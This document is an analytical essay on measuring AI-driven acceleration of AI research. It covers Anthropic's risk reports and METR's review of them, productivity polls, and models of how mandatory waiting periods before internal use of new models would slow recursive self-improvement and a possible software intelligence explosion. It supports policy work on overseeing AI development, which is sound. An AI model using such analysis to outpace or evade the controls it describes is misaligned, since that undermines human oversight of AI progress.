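dprkay finds that a mixture, with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data quite well, and suspects that Anthropic's internal use of Mythos caused part of the later increase. The good fit isn't much evidence for the mixture, because a curve with both a jump and a new slope has an extra number to adjust and will nearly always fit better than one with only a new slope. Still, it shows how much depends on a handful of data points, some of which may not be independent. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model and differ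 from it by less than two points, and dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model.

Unreleased models also explain why Anthropic's published figures kept changing. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic did not claim a sustained doubling caused by AI, and Zvi gives its estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the 1.9 is higher because it includes data from new models that Anthropic has not yet released. Because the three figures rest on different sets of models, and a minimum of 1.5 is compatible with both later figures, they do not show that the laboratory is getting faster by the week.

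### What Anthropic said in August, and what it removed in November

The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report already differed in August. The public version put the speed-up from AI below two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. Using one of the leading indicators in the private version, the outside team calculated an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the team's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

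Whether the speedup is slightly above or below a factor of two matters because Anthropic ties safety commitments to how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but commented as a reader of the review, went further. In a comment that Zvi quotes, she says the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed already.

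Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. The team submitted a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. The team could still say where it had relied on redacted material, and it stated its main conclusions without restriction. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, and that even the people at both organisations who saw the evidence are unsure how to fit it together.

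Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of the conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks the assessment was about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still reviewing. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

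McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide a training method that works, but a weaker reason to hide the size of an effect. According to KSL, the redactions also limited the team's ability to give more detailed estimates of acceleration, though some of those estimates might reveal which areas of research are succeeding. Sharing the evidence confidentially would avoid most of this problem. Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to rivals.

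The redactions matter most for the forecast of future progress. The team saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether the team's view is likely to change again.

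### Why the public figures look calmer

Public measures show much less acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Individual scores are quite uncertain, which makes a recent change of pace hard to see. For example, Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 134, with a range from 130 to 139, which is equivalent to more than half a year of progress.

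The steady public trend and a doubling at Anthropic could both be real. Epoch AI tracks the best released model from any company, so a company that had been behind could improve very quickly for a while without changing the overall trend. The trend also leaves out unreleased models. If Anthropic did spend the year catching up, its acceleration is a poor guide to the whole industry's future pace, and even to Anthropic's own now that it is at the front.

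Company revenue, another public indicator, can mislead in the opposite direction. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total growth sped up without either company needing to grow faster than before.

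The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. His essay predates the November assessment and this evidence concerns a different company, so it doesn't contradict a doubling at Anthropic. But it makes the reliance on easily checked tasks more worrying, because if models can get much better at benchmarks without improving on real research tasks, an index built from benchmarks will overstate how much research has sped up.

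### A tenfold gain on part of a project

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, far more than any estimate of the company's overall speed-up. Even if they were right about their own work, Amdahl's law implies a much smaller speed-up for the company.

A research project that would take 100 days without AI might include 60 days of work that AI speeds up tenfold, such as writing code and fixing broken experiments. The other 40 days might go to things AI doesn't speed up at all, such as waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which result to believe. With AI, the 60 days of work would take 6, so the whole project would take 46 days and go about 2.2 times as fast.

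Making the AI even better at the same tasks would now achieve very little. Even if it did them instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Halving those 40 days instead would cut the project to 26 days, a speed-up of 3.8 times. For the same reason, the staff polls are compatible with a modest speed-up for the company as a whole. If AI made people twelve times faster at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

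The example assumes that researchers do the same project faster. In practice they also run more experiments, some of little value, which compete for the same chips. Redwood Research suggests a definition of personal speed-up that avoids some of this confusion. A company has a fourfold speed-up if it would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have all its technical staff experience four working hours for every hour that passes, without getting tired. This definition includes meetings and thinking as well as coding, and excludes extra work that nobody needed. By that standard, Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic had a fourfold speed-up when its staff were reporting one.

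Capability progress speeds up by less than research does, because part of it comes from growth in training compute, which doesn't speed up just because researchers do. For illustration, if compute and research each contributed half of the old rate of progress, and research then went 2.2 times as fast while compute growth stayed the same, total progress would go 1.6 times as fast. This happens to match the effect of AI calculated above from the 1.9 and the 80%, but if research contributed only a third of the old rate, it would have to go 2.8 times as fast to produce the same 1.6.

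## How much does a researcher lose by using the previous model?

A team that has to wait for the newest model can still use the previous one, so it loses only the extra research that the newest model would have let it do. If the newest model would let the team get 10% more done, the team does about 9% less research during the wait than it would have with that model.

### Opus 4.6 against Fable 5

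The most direct evidence comes from a pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose.) METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

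On this task, going back to Opus 4.6 would reduce a researcher's output by about 44%. But Mythos Preview came out between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Fable 5, released in June. If models became more useful at a steady rate over those four months, the gain was about 16% a month. A researcher whose model was two months out of date would then need about a third more time than one with the newest model to do the same work, and so would produce about a quarter less in the same time.

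The loss across a whole project is probably smaller, because a script's running time is easy to measure, which suits AI agents, and METR had already decided what was worth speeding up. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours with the newest model, and 30 of those hours go to this kind of work. With a model two months older, the 30 hours become 40 and the project takes 110, a 9% loss in speed. I made up the 30 hours, and the true share could be much higher at a laboratory that spends most of its time optimising code.

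The pilot could overstate or understate the loss. METR published it as an unpolished note, which gets less review than its full research posts. The experiment also counts only active human time, so an agent that ran unattended for three extra hours would look no slower, even if it delayed a real project. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits reduced its performance in the pilot, Anthropic's own researchers would lose more by giving up an unrestricted model than the pilot suggests.

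### Six times, then twelve

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, in October 2026 they reported a roughly twelvefold gain in productivity with the company's best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, these figures mean that going back to Mythos 5 would halve their output.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae partly because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain isn't an acceleration of the whole company. The polls were informal votes on Slack, which Brinsa says staff answered with emoji reactions. METR also criticised a more careful survey of Anthropic's staff, done for the company's February risk report, for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse choice of answers. It found that Anthropic had counted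 one missing answer as a "no".

The two polls are also hard to compare because different people may have voted each time, and staff had a few months in between to get better at delegating. Anthropic had also finished training at least one other model, Model 2, between Mythos 5 and the October poll, so the doubling covers more than one step between models.

Still, the ratio between the polls may be more reliable than either number, because the exaggeration cancels out if staff exaggerate by the same factor each time. A doubling over a few months is also fairly close to the 1.8 in METR's pilot. But doubling the speed of the work that AI helps with doesn't double research output. If AI helps with only 55% of the work, cutting the speed-up on that work from twelvefold to sixfold lowers the overall speed-up only from about 2 to about 1.85. Staff would then lose around 8% of their output by giving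 up the better model, even though their reported productivity would halve.

Surveys that ask about value instead of speed also suggest a smaller loss. In METR's spring 2026 survey, the median estimates were that AI made respondents' work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Looking back, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, compared with twice as valuable in March 2026, an increase of about 54% in a year, or a little over 7% every two months. This increase includes what people learned about using AI over the year, so the models themselves probably contributed less. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier gaps between how much AI seemed to help and how much it did.

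A researcher must also lose less by giving up the newest model than by giving up AI altogether. When Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, Redwood Research guessed that they were really working about 1.55 times as fast as they would without AI, and thought well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If 1.55 was right, taking away every model would have reduced those employees' output by about 35%, and taking away only Mythos Preview would have reduced it by less. AI has become more useful since then, so the maximum loss has risen, but the estimate still makes it hard to believe that losing one model would halve a laboratory's research.

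### Why larger gaps on benchmarks can matter less

Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, its best model made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. If progress was steady, the speedup grew by roughly 30% a month, and a model two months older would have made the program about 31 times as fast.

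A training job that took 52 minutes with the original program would now take one minute with the new model's version and about 1 minute 40 seconds with the older model's. If the researcher then spends an hour working out what the result means, the extra 40 seconds hardly matter. Good engineers have also spent years improving a large laboratory's main training code, so it has much less waste left to remove. And researchers waiting for a new model can keep running the code that earlier models have already made faster.

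METR's time horizons offer another measure of the gap between models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. A model two months behind would have about 82% of the newest model's horizon at the older pace and about 68% at the newer one. The post predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

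A model with two-thirds of the horizon can often do much more than two-thirds of the work, because a researcher can divide a task. If the new model can manage a 12-hour job and the old one an 8-hour job, the researcher might give the old one two 6-hour pieces and check the work in between, which might take twenty minutes. The researcher loses more when the job doesn't divide well, or when they are running ten agents and have no time for ten extra checks. METR's test also can't measure the best models' horizons precisely, because those models now do so well on its tasks.

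A small difference in average scores can hide a difference that matters. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports a test by the technology site VentureBeat, which planted five kinds of bug in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each model three attempts at each. Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts and Opus 5.5 in 9. When VentureBeat raised the limit on how many steps a model could take from 70 to 100, Opus 5.5 also succeeded in 10. Both models fixed the easiest bug every time, and neither could fix the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. Only nine of each model's 15 attempts could therefore show a difference between them, which is far too few to conclude much.

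Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, has a similar impression from general use. He finds Fable 5.2 not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but clearly better on difficult, complex or long tasks. If that holds inside a laboratory, a delay would barely affect most of a researcher's week, and most of the loss would come from a few hard problems. The average loss could then be small even if one important project stopped completely.

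### How old is the previous model?

All these estimates depend on how much time separates successive models. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview followed two months later. The unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly a month or two apart. So the previous model is usually quite recent, and a researcher who has to use it loses little.

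New frontier models come out less often than release dates suggest. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* counts four new Claude models between 22 September and 9 November 2026, which together replaced the whole range. Most were cheaper models for customers who don't need the strongest one, and a researcher who already had Fable 5.2 would lose nothing by waiting for Haiku 5.5.

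When the wait is longer than the gap between models, however, researchers fall more than one model behind. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 45 days. Under a 14-day wait, its researchers use the previous model for 14 days and then the newest one for 31. Under a 90-day wait that covers every new model, they always work with one at least two generations old. At the rate of improvement in METR's pilot, tasks like the fine-tuning script would take about 55% longer with a model 90 days out of date.

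### When companies took models away

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted their own staff's use of new models. These restrictions might have shown how much researchers lose by waiting, but no one seems to have published a measurement of their effect on research output.

OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. In principle, this pause was more like a waiting period than the company's later ones, because it concerned the use of a particular model. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published which projects had relied on the model, what researchers used instead or how long they had to do so, and outsiders would need those details to learn from the pause.

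The August slowdown was broader. On 7 August, OpenAI paused any activity on its unreleased Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The Standard reports that the company later said it had also paused model testing for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks began, so outsiders can't compare the weeks before and after. OpenAI published figures on how it reassigned its computing power, but they don't show how much its researchers found out.

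In September, after another security incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model run programs, edit files or search the web, which is most of what makes it useful as a research agent. The pause did not apply to older models, and its wording did not cover asking the newest ones for advice or code. OpenAI gave no end date when it announced the pause. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, within about two months of pausing. These releases are weak evidence of how much the pause slowed OpenAI's research, since it may have done much of the work on them beforehand. Because training stopped along with tool use, any fall in output would have had at least two causes.

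OpenAI has since shared data that might help, showing how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI proposed using this to measure the pace of development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A slowdown in research could make perplexity fall more slowly. But each large training run uses ideas from many months of work, so the effect of a few weeks with weaker assistants would probably be too small to see.

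Anthropic's delay in fully deploying a frontier model internally is harder still to interpret. The Straits Times reports the delay but not its length. The word "full" suggests that some staff had the model while others waited, but comparing the two groups could mislead because Anthropic presumably didn't assign access at random. The people with early access may have been testing the model's safety, in which case we couldn't infer from their output what capability researchers would have done with it. Over the same autumn, Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run and moved staff into security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues. Either change could have slowed capability research even if everyone had had the new model from the first day.

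### Assigning the models at random

A randomised trial inside a laboratory would avoid most of these problems. The laboratory would randomly assign research teams to use either the newest model or the previous one, then compare what they achieved over several weeks.

Such a trial is easier to run than one in which half the participants give up AI, because researchers would probably mind using last month's model much less than having no AI at all. METR began a trial of the second kind in August 2025, after its first had found that AI slowed developers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused probably included the people who would have gained most from AI, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

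It would still be hard to say how many hours each task took when someone runs several agents at once, which is a good reason to measure whole projects. Before the draw, each team would write down its goal, such as training a model to a given score with 10% less computing power. Other people would then judge when the team had succeeded, without knowing which model it had used. Measuring whole projects would also capture the time spent choosing experiments and recovering from bad ideas, which METR's fine-tuning pilot mostly left out.

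The laboratory should assign models to teams rather than individuals. If two people share a codebase, both benefit when one uses a better model, so a trial that compared individuals would understate the gap. Each team should also get a fixed amount of computing power. Otherwise the teams with the new model might launch more experiments and take chips from the others, making the previous model look worse than it would during a real delay, when nobody has the new one.

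The main difficulty in measuring this loss is the number of projects a trial would need. In an analysis of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI made their assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on the true gains, but the range suggests that people differ far more than adjacent models do. Projects also vary. If their durations typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6, a trial would need about 12 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of 1.8 times, and about 360 in each group to detect a 10% loss. Comparing each team with its own earlier work might halve the variation and reduce the 360 to about 90, which is still a lot of projects for one laboratory.

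A company could spread the trial over several new models and combine the results. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a convenient starting point. When each wait ends, the company could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its capability teams and make the other half wait another month.

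## How does a wait become lost progress, and do the losses compound?

Suppose a laboratory's capability researchers have to wait w days before they can use a new model. Their research goes at speed u_old during the wait and at speed u_new after it. In w days at the old speed, they do as much as they could have done in w × u_old/u_new days with the new model. The difference is the time they lose:

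lost days = w × (1 − u_old/u_new)

If research goes 1.25 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a 60-day wait loses 12 days. If it goes twice as fast, the wait loses 30 days. A 14-day wait loses about 3 days at the first ratio and 7 at the second.

These ratios are illustrative, and the evidence on real models supports a wide range of losses. If research ran 9% slower without the new model, as in the earlier example of a whole project, a 60-day wait would lose five to six days of progress. The loss would be 27 days if the new model were as far ahead of the old one as Claude Fable 5 was of Opus 4.6, and if all research were like the script that METR asked people to speed up.

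A rule that covers every new frontier model causes a new loss with each one. If five models each improve on the last by the same amount, 60-day waits add up to 60 days of calendar delay at the 1.25 ratio and 150 days at the ratio of two. The total could range from zero, if new models were no more useful for research than old ones, to the full 300 days, if research stopped completely whenever the newest model was off limits, as Häggström assumed.

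This sum works only if each wait ends before the next model is ready. Otherwise, it is easier to treat progress as continuous.

### Always two months behind

Let x be the capability of the laboratory's best model, on a scale where research goes twice as fast when x doubles. With no wait, capability grows in proportion to itself, so dx/dt = a·x(t). The constant a sets the doubling time, which I'll take to be six months. Under a waiting period of length w, researchers always use the model from w ago, and today's progress depends on how good that model was:

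dx/dt = a·x(t − w)

Growth settles to a steady exponential rate λ, which solves λ = a·exp(−λw). The exponential term is the capability of the model in use divided by the capability of the newest one.

| Wait | Doubling time | Added time over five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | None |
| 14 days | 6.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 months | 7.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 months | 7.8 months | 9.1 months |

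The wait partly offsets its own effect, because slower progress leaves the newest model less far ahead of older ones. A two-month-old model would be 79% as capable as the newest at the original pace, but is 83% as capable at the slower pace.

For short waits, each day of waiting delays progress by a number of days roughly equal to the natural logarithm of the factor by which better models speed up research over the whole period. Five doublings are a 32-fold speed-up, and the natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.5, so each day of waiting becomes about three and a half days of delay by the end. If better models only tripled the speed of research, each day of waiting would become about 1.1 days of delay.

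The equation probably overstates how much a wait slows a present-day laboratory, because it counts only the models' contribution to research. People and chips contribute too, and they don't get worse during a wait. The equation also assumes that a new idea improves the model immediately, but training takes time. If the loop already contains a three-month lag and capability doubles every six months, adding a two-month wait lengthens the doubling time to 7.0 months, rather than the 7.3 months the equation gives without that lag.

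A fixed wait rules out runaway growth in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose that doubling capability makes progress four times as fast, for example dx/dt = x²/12, where x is capability, t is time in months, and x starts at 1. Without a wait, capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine, and infinity after twelve. With a three-month wait, progress in the first three months depends only on models that already existed at the start, so capability is finite at month 3. Progress in the next three months depends on models from the first three, so capability is also finite at month 6, and the same is true of every later period. If all the models from before the start had a capability of 1, capability at month 12 is about 2.9.

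It then reaches about 47 at month 24 and about 4,500 at month 30. Amodei's comparison with a control rod is right in that a wait prevents the mathematical explosion, but growth over those six months is still so fast that people living through it might not notice the difference.

A wait of a given length slows progress by a larger factor when the loop is faster. If capability would otherwise double every day, a 60-day wait raises the doubling time to about 15 days. This is a 15-fold slowdown, though capability would still double about 24 times in a year. The same wait causes only about a 1.2-fold slowdown when the original doubling time is six months.

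### Does lost time earn interest?

If a laboratory's rate of progress depends only on how capable its current model is, a laboratory that loses a month at the start reaches every later milestone a month later than an otherwise identical one that lost no time. At each step, it has the same model the other laboratory had, so the step takes the same amount of time.

The gap in capability can still widen while the late laboratory stays one month behind. When capability doubles every six months, the late laboratory is at 89% of the other's level. If growth speeds up until capability doubles every month, it is at 50%.

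This holds whether ideas are getting easier or harder to find, but it assumes that nothing else affecting research changes with the calendar date, and computing power changes a great deal.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose progress depends on its best AI model and on the computing power it devotes to capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgments and fills in the rest with illustrative numbers. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If it stops capability research for the first 12 months, it gets there only 5.2 months later than it would have at full speed.

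The delay shrinks because the laboratory missed the year when it would have had the least computing power. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it resumes with four times as much, which in the scenario makes research twice as fast with the same model. By the same formula, stopping for the first two months would delay the end by about 22 days. The earliest milestones are still late by the full length of the stop, whether 12 months or two, so the delay at the end understates how late the laboratory is before then.

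In Gan's model, the delay stays at exactly 12 months only if the laboratory limits the computing power it gives capability research after the pause. Capability research gets only as much as it would have had on the original schedule, which is an eighth of the laboratory's total instead of half. The rest goes to safety research and customers, and the laboratory repeats its original path a year late.

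The paper also covers a rule much closer to a waiting period, in which capability research must use the model from some months earlier. With a lag of 21 months, no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. That is less than 0.6 days of delay per day of waiting, far below the 2.6 days in Gould and Bostock's simulation of a 14-day wait.

The difference is mostly due to the length of the lag. In Gan's scenario, better models make research ten times faster between start and finish, so the logarithm rule gives 2.3 days of delay per day of lag when the lag is very short. Growing computing power lowers this to about 1.8. The ratio keeps falling as the lag gets longer, because there is a limit to how much an old model can slow research. Even if the laboratory never used a better model than its first, growing computing power would let it finish about 12 months late. Multiplying the delay per day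 of a two-week lag by the number of days in a nine-month lag would therefore overstate the total delay.

In practice, a waiting period's effect on the supply of computing power depends on whether the rule also delays the model's release. A company that can sell its new model during the wait still gets revenue to buy chips. If it can't, it may have less to spend, and more of the delay could become permanent.

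If researchers have to wait to use every new model, each wait adds a new loss while growing computing power reduces the earlier ones. The total delay may still grow for years, but by less than the sum of the individual losses.

### When ideas get harder to find

A wait costs more when successive models are further apart. How far apart they are depends partly on how much research it takes to improve AI software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation in general. One common form is:

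dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can reach the same capability with half the training compute, and R is research effort. If the exponent λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make fewer than twice as many discoveries, perhaps because some of them work on the same idea. If β is above zero, a given amount of effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as software gets better. This has been the usual pattern in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research.

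The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. If λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Whether r is above or below 1 matters most if AI takes over all the research. A fixed stock of chips could then run twice as many AI researchers each time software efficiency doubled, so research effort would double too. But the next doubling would also be harder. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1:

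- If r is 1, the extra effort exactly makes up for the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes six months.
- If r is 2, the next doublings take 4.2 months, 3 months and 2.1 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into 21 months.
- If r is 0.5, they take 12 months, 24 months and 48 months, and progress fizzles out.

If r is above 1, the newest model gets further ahead of the one from 60 days earlier, so each 60-day wait delays progress by more than the last, up to the full 60 days. If r is below 1 and there are no new chips, that lead shrinks and each wait delays progress by less.

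Laboratories are not in this situation yet, because people still do part of the research and the number of chips keeps growing. How close they are to it depends partly on r.

### Forethought's case for a software explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report published by the research group Forethought, argues that r is probably above 1. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They hold hardware fixed to address a common objection to an intelligence explosion, that making better chips would take too long. This objection would fail if software alone could cause the acceleration.

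They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, the best algorithms of 2017 needed about an eighteenth of the computing power required for the same performance in 2012. Across several kinds of evidence, they find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. They conclude that the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

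The comparison is weakest where it uses the number of researchers to measure research effort, because laboratories have also given their researchers many more chips for experiments. If some of the progress came from those chips, the researchers alone achieved less than the comparison suggests, and r for a laboratory with fixed hardware is lower.

Eth and Davidson discuss two other obstacles. Computing power for experiments is limited, and training each generation of AI could take months. They think better algorithms could get around both, since improvements that reduce the computing power needed to train a model also shorten experiments and training runs.

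A legal wait would stay the same length even as better algorithms shortened training. If training takes three months, a 60-day wait makes the cycle of training and waiting two-thirds longer than training alone. If training takes three weeks, the same wait makes the cycle almost four times as long as training alone. A fixed wait would therefore slow progress much more in the scenario that worries Eth and Davidson than it would now.

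### Nine hundred times the labour

Limited computing power is the most common reason for doubting that AI researchers could speed up progress very much. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered an extreme case for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They imagined a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. The company would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing as before.

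The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Small experiments would gain the most, since much of their time goes to writing code. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human feedback, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not help GPT-1 or GPT-2, so many small experiments might not have revealed how useful it was.

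They disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. One said that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could help a great deal. A company might also save a lot by avoiding misguided experiments, such as those where the researcher realises only at the end that the question made no sense.

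Even a 20-fold gain, the top of the interviewees' range, is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. If each doubling of labour had the same effect, a 20-fold gain would mean that one doubling makes progress about 1.36 times as fast, and a 2-fold gain would mean 1.07 times as fast. The laboratory would then lose only 4 to 16 days by waiting 60 days to use a new model that doubled its effective labour. The true loss is probably higher, because the first doubling of labour should help more than the tenth, when the chips are already busy. The estimates also come from only five interviewees, found through Forethought's professional contacts, and Forethought thinks their views best represent people who expect fast progress.

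How much progress a wait loses depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well, researchers with too few chips can compensate by thinking harder about each experiment. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, extra labour doesn't help once all the chips are in use. In that case, losing access to a better assistant doesn't slow progress as long as the old one can keep the chips busy with equally good experiments.

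Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which computing power for experiments is the only input to better algorithms. Because the model omits human and AI labour, it rules out a software explosion by assumption. They combine the model with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when time horizons and computing power for research both grew at steady exponential rates. In the model, growth in time horizons is therefore proportional to growth in computing power, so halving growth in computing power halves growth in time horizons.

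Applying this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, suggests that a model able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, four years later than if computing power had kept to its old trend.

Taken literally, the same model implies that a waiting period would not slow progress, because it assumes that the quality of the research assistant has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, and chose it partly because it keeps the mathematics simple.

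We can't tell from their data whether it is true. Many things at OpenAI grew exponentially in those years, including its staff, so the two trends don't show that computing power was the cause. They also compared larger and smaller models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as their theory predicts. But this tests the effect of training a larger model with the same algorithms, whereas a waiting period affects how quickly people find new ones.

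An appendix adds human researchers to the equation, and the forecast barely changes. Halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small mainly because staff numbers were growing slowly compared with computing power. The appendix still gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research, so if a new model doubled the laboratory's effective labour, research would go about 1.6 times as fast, and a 60-day wait would lose about 22 days.

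More recent evidence also counts against leaving labour out of the model. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled, by METR's estimate, without faster growth in its training compute. The model could still fit this evidence if computing power for experiments had grown much faster over the same period.

### Nine per cent a point

Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists try to measure the whole feedback loop instead of assuming that labour or computing power controls it. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

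They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research as the one before. They also estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to take no longer than the last, those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

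Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own gains from AI that the actual productivity gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about 1.5 times as productive. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

I would not put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%. The estimate of r assumes software improves threefold a year, but the paper also cites a tenfold estimate. With tenfold improvement and everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs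 have been growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than 1. The 9% may also be too high, since engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is also what we would most like to know to estimate the effect of a waiting period.

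The feedback could also be strong for a while and then weaken. AI might get very good at making code run faster on chips but remain poor at inventing new model designs. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". During one, the newest model might be much more useful than the last, so a wait would cause an unusually large loss of progress, while a wait of the same length a year later might cause very little.

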